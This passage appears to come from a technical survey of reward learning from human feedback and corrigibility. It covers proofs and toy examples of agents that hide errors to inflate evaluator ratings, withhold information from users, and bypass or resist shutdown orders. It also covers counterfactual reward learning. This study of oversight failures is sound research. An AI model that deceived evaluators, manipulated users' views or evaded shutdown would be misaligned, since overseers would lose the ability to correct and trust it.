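Lang and colleagues give the two kinds of failure formal definitions. For a policy π, let J(π) be its average true return and J_obs(π) the average return the evaluator estimates. E⁺(π) is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates and E⁻(π) the average amount by which they underestimate, so

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if it makes the evaluator overestimate more (a higher E⁺) and looks better to the evaluator (a higher J_obs). The agent that discards errors does this, with an E⁺ of 1.5 compared with 0 for the agent that logs them. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

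A policy shows overjustification if, compared with a reference policy, it reduces the evaluator's underestimation error (E⁻) but also achieves a lower true return (J). Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student spending an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work. The advisor is better informed, but the student is worse off because no time is left to plan the next steps.

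They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of these faults relative to any optimal policy that RLHF would not have selected. This is because the selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must also be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which together with the lower J is overjustification.

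The theorem requires that each state always produce the same observation. It is also about averages, so an agent can show deceptive inflation overall while reporting some failures honestly. It describes the best policy under unlimited comparisons, and a real training run may not reach that policy.

Lang and colleagues checked the predictions with a simulated evaluator. They fitted a reward model to the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible courses of events, then computed the best policy for that reward model. They varied the evaluator's suspicion and the penalty for hidden failures. In the CUDA example, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted. In a companion example, described below, the agent's behavior differed from the prediction in four settings.

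These tests confirm the mathematics in very small worlds with artificial evaluators, but real evaluators make such mistakes too. In an experiment OpenAI described in 2017, people watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and colleagues also cite work by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can teach language models to mislead human evaluators with limited time.

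Their analysis assumes that observations depend only on the state of the world. This favours the designer because it rules out an agent that simply tells the evaluator how things went.

### Does a correct model of the evaluator's view repair this?

The obvious fix is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the feedback model, so that the learner reads a good rating as approval of what the evaluator thought had happened. Lang and colleagues assume that the designer knows the model of those beliefs, B, exactly, and ask how much the learner could then find out about the true return from unlimited comparisons.

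The answer depends on a set called the ambiguity. It contains every change to the return function that some reward function over states could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible log. The feedback determines the return function only up to these changes and an added constant, so even a learner with a perfect feedback model cannot choose among the remaining candidates without further assumptions.

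In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so the evaluator's ratings determine only an average value for the two cases. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, the true values of 11 and 11 fit the ratings no better than 21 for a success with errors discarded and 1 for a success with errors logged. Under these false values, discarding errors is worth 8 on average and logging them −1.5, so the agent would hide its errors again, even though its feedback model is now correct.

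The companion example has no ambiguity. An agent earns 1 point for installing Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library, for 5 more. A successful NumPy installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on verbose logging, which loses it 1 point because the evaluator dislikes long logs. Suppose again that half of all attempts succeed. Installing quietly is best, with an average return of 3, compared with 2.5 for verbose installation and 1 for stopping after Python.

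An agent trained with standard RLHF never installs NumPy quietly here. If the evaluator assigns a probability above 0.3 to success when the log is silent, the agent skips the installation and still gets credit for it. Below 0.3, the agent installs NumPy with verbose logging to show that it did the work.

A learner that knows the evaluator's belief can do better. Failures are visible, and a failed NumPy attempt is worth 0 after Python has been installed and −1 otherwise, so the learner can infer that installing Python is worth 1. If the evaluator thinks silence means success half the time, they value a silent log at 3.5, halfway between 1 and the value of a quiet success. The learner can then infer the correct value of a quiet success, which is 6.

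The calculation depends on having the right figure for the evaluator's trust. If the designer entered 0.9 instead of 0.5, the learner would solve 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 3.5 and conclude that a quiet success is worth about 3.8. Quiet installation would then seem worth 1.9 on average, and the agent would go back to verbose logging. Any figure below 0.625 would still have produced the right choice. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes a proportionally small error in the return function. The constant of proportionality can be large when the evaluator's beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity.

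In four test cases, two from each example, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner with the correct belief model found it in three. That learner failed in one CUDA case and succeeded in the other, although the theory predicts that ambiguity remains there too. Lang and colleagues attribute this success to luck. They also construct an example in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the evaluator's limited view.

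### Beliefs about features

These calculations took the evaluator's beliefs from a table with a few entries. For a real task, the designer would need a probability for every course of events given every possible log, and people don't hold beliefs that detailed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole.

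Their human belief model has four parts. One is a list of features the person cares about. Another is the ontology λ, which gives the true strength of each feature in each course of events. The feature belief function ε gives the strength the person believes each feature to have, given what they observe. The last part is a set of permitted weights, where a weight w says how much the person likes a feature. The true return and the feedback are then

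G(s) = Σ λ_f(s) w_f and F(o) = Σ ε_f(o) w_f,

where both sums run over the features f. The learner sees F and wants G. Given the model, it looks for weights that explain the feedback and applies them to the true features.

Lang and Forré call a model complete if all permitted weights that explain the feedback give the same true return. This holds if every combination of features that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the person at some point believes they are seeing. The person may therefore misjudge many observations, provided the model describes the misjudgments and the other observations make up for them.

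They illustrate this with an evaluator of code who cares about validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security holes. The evaluator sees four blocks of code and overlooks the only security hole. The ratings therefore don't determine the weight on security holes, so even a return function that rewards them fits perfectly. If the evaluator also sees a fifth block and notices the hole in it, the model becomes complete, even though the evaluator still misses the other one.

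An example with invented numbers shows what the belief model adds. Suppose a security hole is worth −10 and validity is worth 2. The evaluator rates the block with the overlooked hole at 2 and the block with the noticed hole at −8. A learner that assumes the evaluator sees everything has contradictory ratings for two blocks with the same features, so it averages them to −3 and infers that a hole is worth −5. If the evaluator overlooked nine holes for each one they noticed, the average would be 1 and the learner would infer that a hole is worth only −1. A learner with the correct belief model infers −10 in both cases, because it accounts for which ratings were of code the evaluator believed to be safe.

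### A model that covers the true one

Nobody can list all the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré weaken the requirement. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every pair of return and feedback that the other can. If a model is complete and covers the true one, any weights in it that explain the feedback give the correct return, even if its features are very different from the person's.

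The two conditions can conflict, because a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. A designer who adds features or permits more weights for safety may therefore lose completeness. Lang and Forré show this with a two-by-two grid where a hand should press a button and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. If the designer assumes that rotating or reflecting the scene leaves its value unchanged, there is no ambiguity. Without that assumption, the learner could reward a press in one position and punish it equally in the mirror-image position, and the evaluator's ratings could not rule this out because the two positions look alike from below.

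Lang and Forré suggest getting a covering model in practice by using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. The person's concepts would need to be linear combinations of these representations, which Lang and Forré consider plausible because researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to directions in the internal activity of language models. The designer would fit a linear reward function to the person's ratings, using a version of the AI model that stands in for the person's understanding of what they observed. The designer would then apply the same reward function to the full model's representation of what really happened.

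The AI model that stands in for the person has to share the person's blind spots, which Lang and Forré call the most speculative part of the proposal. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable copy from earlier in its training. If the person only lacks information that greater ability would not help to infer, showing the model the same limited observations should be enough. This differs from ordinary RLHF only in what the reward model sees during training.

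Errors in the stand-in would cause the same kind of problems as errors in a hand-written feedback model. If it flags security holes that the person overlooks, the learner will treat the person's good ratings as approval of code with holes. If it misses holes that the person notices, the learner will attribute the bad ratings to some other feature of the code. And if the person never notices a certain kind of flaw, the learner can't determine that flaw's weight in the reward, even with a perfect stand-in. The paper is theoretical and does not test the proposal.

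Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that approaches of this kind need hand-specified belief states, which do not carry over to open-ended tasks in natural language. They leave the evaluator's view limited and train a second model, the monitor, to read the agent's whole record and point out deception. A fixed verifier checks each accusation and, if the record supports it, subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. The monitor keeps learning, so the agent can't find a permanent way around it.

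The guarantee depends on the verifier, which should score the monitor +c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly finding none, and −c otherwise. A correct report then beats any incorrect one by at least c, and still scores higher on average if the verifier's average score for each report is off by less than c/2. If the penalty also exceeds whatever the agent can gain by deceiving, and some honest policy is truly optimal, neither the agent nor the monitor does better by being dishonest. In tests with small language models, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task and by 39.8% at completing a simulated shopping task without deception.

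The designer no longer has to describe what the evaluator believes, but needs a complete record of what the agent did. The error limit of c/2 also applies to every record the agent could produce, including kinds that first appear after training begins.

### Hiding things for the user's benefit

In all these cases the agent hides things because it benefits when the evaluator is mistaken. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that wants exactly what the user wants would ever hide things. They extend the cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which only the human knows the shared reward function, to worlds that each player sees only in part. An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give the human strictly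 more information.

Sharing the user's goal removes the assistant's motive to hide errors in the CUDA example. In this version, logging is off by default and an installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. The user's best choice without a log is to do nothing, for 0 points. A log lets the user run the experiment only when it will succeed, for an average of 0.5, so the best assistant turns logging on and reveals its own errors.

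An assistant may need to interfere with what the user sees if it knows something the user doesn't and cannot tell them. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, only some of which are compatible with their other software. The assistant knows which ones, so it removes the rest, and the user picks one that works. Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason to interfere disappears if the assistant can send messages freely. It also disappears if we judge the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action, because a user who knows how the assistant edits the list learns more from the short list than from the full one.

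A user who knows the assistant's policy can also form accurate probabilities despite the interference, which is why Emmons and colleagues do not call it deception. Accurate probabilities may still leave a person poorly informed if the assistant's goals differ from theirs. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an AI that sees a string of zeros and ones and chooses what to reveal to a human. The human wants to guess each digit correctly, and the AI wants the human to guess 1 as often as possible. When the AI reveals whatever best serves its own goal, the human can do at most 1.5 times as well as they would with no help.

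An assistant may also interfere with what the user sees in order to learn the user's preferences. For example, a user is choosing between two computers for a job. They care a lot whether a machine is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the processor's brand. If both machines use ordinary processors, the choice reveals only the preferred brand. The assistant will later have to choose between the two types for the user, so it makes one of the machines look like a graphics machine to see which type the user picks.

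A direct learning agent would have the same motive. A user who trusts the display ends up with a false belief and perhaps the wrong brand of processor, while the assistant learns something true. Emmons and colleagues prove that such tricks are unnecessary if the user and assistant can talk freely with each other. They caution that messages take people time and that people and AI systems will sometimes misunderstand each other.

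The feedback model itself can also give an assistant reason to interfere. Suppose a user must choose between two settings of a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A summary shows only which is better, so a user who reads it expects the better setting to be worth 4. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 picks the worse setting more often when the difference looks small.

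| What the assistant shows | Chance of choosing the better setting | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual, if the better setting is worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, if the better setting is worth 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Manual, on average | 87% | 3.86 |

The assistant therefore withholds the manual. Emmons and colleagues show that for every positive β there is a situation in which the best assistant for a Boltzmann-rational user must interfere, even if neither of them has private information. The assistant's reason for withholding the manual depends on its model of how people err, since a user who always picked the better setting would lose nothing by seeing it.

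They also simulated a user choosing among five products, each worth the sum of its two attributes. The user sees one attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the other attribute of two of them. The assistant can hide products from the user. When β was 0.01, so that the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, effectively making the choice itself. With a more rational user, hiding four products wasted too much of what the user knew.

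If the designer wrongly set β to 0.01, the assistant would therefore take the choice away from a competent user. It would also get no evidence of the mistake, because a user with only one product left will choose it whatever their β is.

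## Does the learner still accept correction when its model is wrong?

A designer who cannot rule out errors in the feedback model will at least want to be able to intervene when they appear. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it tolerates, or ideally assists, people's attempts to change its goal or switch it off. Most agents have a reason to resist shutdown, whatever their goals, because they cannot achieve them once they are off. Reward learning seems to remove that reason. An agent that is unsure of the true reward can treat a shutdown order as feedback suggesting that what it was about to do was bad, and it should then prefer to stop.

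### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this hope into a theorem. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to its user. The user knows U, and the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the user either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let p(U) be the probability that the user allows an action of value U. The robot's incentive to wait is

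Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

which is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative. A rational user allows the action only when U is not negative. Waiting is then never the worse choice, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The function p is a feedback model for the only feedback in the game. If the robot believes that the user presses the switch at random, p is a constant and waiting is never better than the best alternative. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

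Δ = σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

p′ is the slope of p, which measures how much more readily the user allows better actions, and C is the event that the user overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were unrelated to U, as a lightning strike would be. The robot therefore defers only if it is uncertain and also takes the user's decisions to be informative.

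An invented example shows how quickly the robot's incentive to accept correction shrinks as it becomes more confident. An action gains the user 10 if it is good and loses the user 50 if it is bad, and the robot assumes that the user decides wrongly with some fixed probability.

| Robot's probability that the action is bad | Value of acting at once | Error rate below which the robot waits |
|---|---|---|
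| 10% | 4.0 | 36% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.94 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 10 | None |

In the last row, any chance that the user will make a mistake gives the robot a reason to bypass the switch. Sometimes that is right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But the theorem assumes that the robot's prior and feedback model, which determine its confidence and its estimate of the user's errors, are correct. "The Off-Switch Game" warns that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and leaves the effects of a wrong model to future work.

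*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the assumption that interventions are informative as an engineering commitment, since nobody can infer both a person's reward and their rationality from behaviour alone. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent might not value learning, and that one that does might still not learn our actual preferences.

### A sign error in the reward function

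Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built small games in which the theorem's premise is false. In CIRL, the cooperative game described earlier, only the human knows the reward. The agent has a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action either earns 2 or loses 50. The human, who knows θ, orders one of the two actions, and the agent treats the order as evidence about θ. There is also a 10% chance, which the agent does not consider, that a programming mistake has flipped a sign, so that the agent values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

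The faulty agent is still uncertain about θ and still learns from orders, but it takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it values that action at 2 if θ is 0 and at 54 if θ is 1. The agent is faulty and θ is 1 in 10% × 50% = 5% of cases, which contributes 5% × −50 = −2.5 to the expected result. No outcome earns more than 2, so the other 95% of cases add at most 1.9, and the human loses on average whatever orders they give.

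Adding an off switch to the game does not help. Suppose the human can order the agent to shut down after it starts on the risky course. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty agent expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the order.

Carey next considers an agent with a hard-coded rule that makes it shut down when told to, but that otherwise reasons as before. The human can now order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one anyway. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

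This gain lasts only as long as the agent has to pass the point where the switch works. If another route exists, the faulty agent takes it, which brings back the −2.5. The agent predicts that it would obey a shutdown order and that people occasionally give wrong orders, so the only sure way to finish its task is to go where no order can reach it.

Carey tried to repair this by paying the agent to shut down:

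| Payment for shutting down | What happens |
|---|---|
| A large fixed reward | Working and faulty agents both shut down, and the human gets 0 |
| What the agent expected from carrying on, when the way round costs a little | The faulty agent allows the shutdown, and the human can get 0.9 again |
| The same payment, when the way round earns a little | The faulty agent goes round the switch, and the human loses on average |

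The route around the switch might bring the agent some reward if, for example, it could put the switch's hardware to another use. The designer could adjust the agent's rewards so that it is exactly indifferent between the two routes, but then the theory doesn't determine which one it takes.

### From a wrong formula to a wrong prior or feedback model

In these games, the agent's prior over θ and its feedback model are correct, but the formula that turns θ into a reward is wrong. Carey points out that a wrong prior causes the same problem after a trivial change to the games, because the earlier theorems assume a correct posterior. The agent computes its posterior from the prior and the feedback model, so an error in either violates that assumption.

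Carey's first game can show this with the correct formula, 2 − 52θ. The risky action is then better only if the agent's probability for θ = 1 is below 1/52. Suppose the agent assumes that one order in 200 is wrong. An order to take the safe action then multiplies the odds on θ = 1 by 199. If the designer set the prior probability of θ = 1 below about one in 10,000, one order leaves the probability below 1/52, and the agent treats the order as a mistake. If the agent treats orders as independent, a second order multiplies the odds by 199 again, so repeated orders will eventually make it comply unless the prior probability is zero.

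Now suppose the prior is right, but there is a 10% chance that the designer has swapped two entries in the feedback model. An agent with the swapped entries takes an order for the safe action as evidence that the risky one is good. When θ is 1, it receives the correct order and does the opposite. The human again loses 50 in 5% of cases, and even the best possible orders lead to an average loss of about 1.1.

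The error can also be subtler. After hearing "rock" three times from the fool and assuming he was 90% accurate, the agent gave rocks a probability of 0.9986. If its user now orders it to gather diamonds, and it assumes the user is also 90% accurate, one order lowers the probability of rocks only to 0.988. The user has to give the order four times before the agent changes course, and each further visit to the fool cancels one order.

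A designer who fears such mistakes could deliberately make the agent trust its evidence less than it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in the off-switch game by varying the robot's uncertainty about the user's preferences. More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait. But the robot was most valuable to its user when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

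### Obeying first and judging later

Obeying every order can also do harm. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, point out that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. They study a robot that receives an order at every step, infers the reward from the orders so far, and decides whether to obey. If the robot's model is correct, acting on its posterior does at least as well on average in every round as always obeying. The best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational.

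Milli and colleagues call the extra reward a robot earns by using its own judgement instead of obeying the autonomy advantage, and they show that a wrong model can turn it into a loss. In their simulations, the human's reward depended on ten features of each action. A robot that modelled fewer features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes earned less than a robot that always obeyed. A robot that modelled extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but still earned more than one that always obeyed. They therefore advise designers who are unsure to give the robot too many features instead of too few.

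Most of their simulated robots ignored the prior and adopted the reward function that made the orders most probable, which is simpler than full Bayesian inference. A wrong noise level does not harm such a robot, just as a wrong β did no harm in Skalse and Abate's theorem. It can mislead a fully Bayesian robot, though, because the noise level determines how much weight the robot gives the orders relative to the prior.

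The simpler method also provides a test for missing features. After a single order, a robot with the right features will nearly always agree with it, because some reward function makes the ordered action the best one. A robot that lacks a feature will often find no such function. Suppose a user chooses stones by weight and colour, but the robot models only weight. If the user asks for a stone of middling weight, neither a preference for heavy stones nor a preference for light ones would make that stone the best choice.

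Milli and colleagues have the robot obey its first ten orders. For each one, it checks whether the reward function inferred from that order alone would have led to the same action. If the actions match almost every time, the robot starts to use its own judgement; otherwise it keeps obeying. Unlike Bayes' rule, this test can reject every hypothesis at once. In the simulations, the robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when they were not.

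Carey objects that the test relies on other parts of the model being right. Suppose the human always chooses a good action over a bad one, but the agent's model treats the two as the same action, and the agent always carries out the bad version. During the trial period it predicts every order perfectly, so it passes the test and then repeats the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the agent will ignore shutdown orders forever. The fool would also pass the test, since the assumption that the user wants rocks would explain everything the user says.

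Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should for now err on the side of obedience. Carey would like a stronger safeguard, a small shutdown module that has code simple enough to verify and that works even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions are all wrong. The agent would also need a reason to keep the module and no reason to disable it, but Carey does not offer a design that achieves this.

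### When the evidence runs out

A learner that defers because it is uncertain will defer less as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers what happens when that learning is complete. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the Arbital article was a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to CHAI, the research centre led by Stuart Russell that supported the work on the off-switch game.

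In Arbital's example, an AI thinks that one of three reward functions is right and that people know which. It begins to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the right one must be the second or the third. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a compromise between those two would earn 0.4, and that people working without the AI would earn 0.6 by pursuing the right one. Shutting down is then better than compromising. But the AI resists shutdown because it could earn 0.9 by staying on, watching people to find out which function is right, and pursuing it more effectively than they could.

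The designer can't prevent this by making the right answer impossible to learn. The AI defers only because it believes that what people do depends on which reward function is right, and that belief also lets it learn from what they do. Once it has learned all it can, it behaves as if its reward function were fixed at the average of the remaining candidates, even if it is still unsure which is right.

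If the prior and the feedback model are correct, this benefits the user, who gets 0.9 instead of 0.6. Arbital accepts that a designer who could write down such a prior would no longer need the AI to be corrigible. The argument therefore matters when further evidence would lead the AI to the wrong reward, as it does for the agent that keeps asking the fool. In Carey's examples, an agent ignores correction because of a mistake. Arbital adds that uncertainty may not even delay resistance, because a capable AI can foresee where its learning will end and resist from the start.

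An agent that is still learning can also have good reason not to defer. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version its deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely.

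| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user's best reply is to refuse version 1 code and approve version 2 code, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, the average payoff is 1.75. The AI therefore does best by sometimes bypassing the user, even though the user is perfectly rational and the AI's model is correct.

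Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI which knows everything its user knows never needs to defer. An AI that wrongly believed this about itself would act the same way. Designers can't always restore deference by keeping the user better informed, because in some of these games the AI defers less when the user is better informed.

### Leaving the feedback model open to correction

Everitt and Hutter (2019) argue that the direct learning agent has two further forms of corrigibility. Because it aims to learn more about the true reward, it has reason to preserve people's ability to give feedback and to avoid steps that would be hard to reverse. They add that both hold only if the feedback model is correct. As a fallback, they propose letting people change the feedback model while the agent is running and making the agent indifferent to such changes.

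Without this indifference, the agent would have a reason to interfere. Suppose the designer wants to correct the entry for the fool. The agent is almost sure that its user wants rocks, and it can foresee that the corrected entry might lead it to try for diamonds later. It currently believes that would be a waste, so it gains by preventing the correction. Arbital describes the same incentive to resist any change to the rule by which an AI learns its goal.

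An indifferent agent chooses every action as if it would use its present feedback model for the rest of its life. This assumption is false, but because of it the agent sees no benefit in blocking a change to the model, and after a change it plans with the new one. Correcting the model can also do more than repeating an order. If the agent has kept a record of the fool's three answers, it can reinterpret all of them with the corrected entry, which lowers its probability for rocks from 0.9986 to 0.5 in one step.

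Indifference removes the motive to resist correction but provides no motive to assist with it. Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that is indifferent to changes in its reward function and can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop. It predicts that its user will want only a million diamonds and will change the reward function once they have them, but it starts the process anyway because its current reward function values every diamond. An agent that is indifferent to changes in its feedback model could likewise commit to an irreversible plan just before the designer corrects the model.

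For the same reason, the agent would not repair the channel people use to correct the model, or protect the model from accidents and malicious changes. The designer could try to reward such behaviour separately, but Everitt and Hutter leave open whether anyone can specify that reward reliably. People also have to notice that the feedback model is wrong. A user who gets rocks when they wanted diamonds will notice quickly, but someone with a mistaken view of what the agent has done may not.

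### What would guarantee obedience

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out conditions under which an off switch is certain to protect the user. Their example is a chatbot that can influence whether its user asks it to stop, and can carry on in a new window if the user does. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the user asks, including in situations where the user would not in fact ask.
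- Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the user asks whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, given what the user knows.
- Caution: shutting the agent down leaves the user no worse off, on average, than an agreed neutral level.

The last requirement prevents the agent from making itself indispensable. Together, the three requirements ensure that the user does not lose on average. Whenever stopping is better, a vigilant user asks for it and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and a cautious agent ensures that stopping is acceptable.

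Carey and Everitt prove a weaker guarantee for an agent that learns its user's values and acts on them. The agent will shut down whenever it should if it has learned those values with certainty, controls its own shutdown, and knows everything the user has observed, and if the user never asks for shutdown unnecessarily. An agent with a wrong feedback model may fail the first condition without being able to tell.

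An agent can also shut down at the right times without being obedient. For example, a chatbot could manipulate its user into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then do the opposite of what they ask. It would shut down exactly when it should, but it would fail the user if their wishes changed so that they simply wanted it to obey. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent continues to serve a user who stays vigilant through every such change of mind if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

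A designer could impose the three requirements directly, as constraints on an agent that pursues some other reward. But vigilance and caution refer to the user's true values, and a designer who could specify those values would have little need for an off switch. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the user, or penalties for actions with large or irreversible effects. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because the guarantee requires the user to be vigilant with probability one.

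Other designs give the agent reasons to accept correction that do not depend on its uncertainty about the reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utility functions guarantees corrigibility in a modified version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) turns a goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates at any time, so people can still correct mistakes made in training. Such an agent may still do serious damage before anyone asks for an update, or prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect of another action.

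Obedience, unlike vigilance and caution, does not refer to the user's values, but the agent still needs a correct idea of what shutting down means. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and would not stop work the system had already handed to other agents.

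## Do counterfactual and decoupled feedback remove the need for a feedback model?

Some designs limit which feedback counts, so the designer need not describe how people respond once the agent has deceived or frightened them. Counterfactual reward learning uses only the feedback that people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Decoupled feedback concerns a state or action other than the one the agent is in or has just taken, so an agent that corrupts its surroundings does not automatically corrupt the judgement of what it did. Both still need assumptions about feedback, though narrower ones.

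### What the envelope would have contained

Armstrong and colleagues explain the counterfactual method with an envelope. Suppose a designer tells an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what is there, so its learning process is uninfluenceable. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write its own reward function and put it inside. The designer can prevent this by referring instead to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but that message gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

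The same idea turns any learning process ρ into an uninfluenceable one. The designer picks a fixed policy π and defines

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ),

where the sum runs over all complete histories h. For each environment μ, the formula works out what would happen under π and applies the original learning rule to the result. The policy the agent really follows does not appear.

For the child choosing a career, let π be "ask your mother". When all four combinations of parental answers were possible, no η fitted the child's original rule. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the new η gives banking probability 1 and medicine 0, whichever parent the child actually asks.

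Like the direct learning agent, this agent has no motive to tamper, because its reward depends on hypothetical feedback that its actions cannot affect. It values real feedback only because it helps predict the hypothetical feedback.

### Who decides which parent is right

Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent on their grid with the money, the stethoscope and the two parents. The standard agent learned from whichever parent it asked first. The counterfactual agent used a default policy of walking straight to the mother. The researchers trained each agent 1,000 times in each setting with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, and scored both on the reward function the mother would name.

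| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, both agents know what the mother would say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money in one turn. The standard agent takes five, because its reward function becomes R_B only after it has asked her. The second row shows the earlier case, in which the standard agent avoids asking anyone and collects the money when it should not.

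In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It averages 5.2 when scored by his answer, but he and the mother disagree half the time. In those cases it collects the wrong object and scores −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45.

These scores depend on the designers' decision that the mother is right, and nothing in the grid makes her a better judge than the father. If the default policy had led to the father, the standard agent's behaviour in the third row would have earned the full 5.2, and an agent that walked to the mother and obeyed her would have averaged 2.25. The experiment shows that the counterfactual agent pursues the reward its default policy would have found, but it cannot show that this is the true reward.

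### Predicting an answer instead of a wish

In 2019, Everitt and Hutter described a fuller version of the design, which needs a safe policy, a causal model that predicts the feedback this policy would have received, and a reward model that converts the predicted feedback into a reward function. The designer might get the safe policy by training an agent in an isolated simulation until it is reasonably competent but still below human level.

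In their example, the safe policy stays in the left half of a map, where it can meet the expert but not the fool. The agent has explored the whole map and heard from both. It works out that the safe policy would have met only the expert, who would have said "diamond", so it pursues diamonds, and visiting the fool again would not change this.

The counterfactual agent no longer has to infer what its user wants from answers of uncertain quality. The earlier agent with two advisers of unknown reliability could never do this, because "the expert is right" and "the fool is right" explained every answer equally well. But under both hypotheses the expert says "diamond", and the counterfactual agent only needs to predict that answer. It can also check such predictions against the answers it hears, whereas it could not check a guess about Θ*, which it never sees.

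The 2019 version claims only that a counterfactual agent may be less sensitive to some errors in the feedback model. Relabelling the candidate rewards, for instance, should do no harm. Suppose the designer has swapped the two columns of the table for the expert and the fool, so that, according to the table, the expert says "diamond" only when the user wants rocks. A direct learning agent that hears "diamond" from the expert becomes certain that the user wants rocks and gathers them. A counterfactual agent makes the same wrong inference, but then uses the same table to predict what the expert would have said under the safe policy. The two mistakes cancel, so it predicts "diamond", which the reward model maps to the correct reward.

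An error in the table that isn't a relabelling can still mislead the agent. If the table wrongly gives the fool the same 90% accuracy as the expert, and the only feedback the agent has heard is the fool saying "rock", it will predict that the expert would say "rock" with probability 0.82 instead of the correct 0.5. The mistake matters only until the agent hears the expert.

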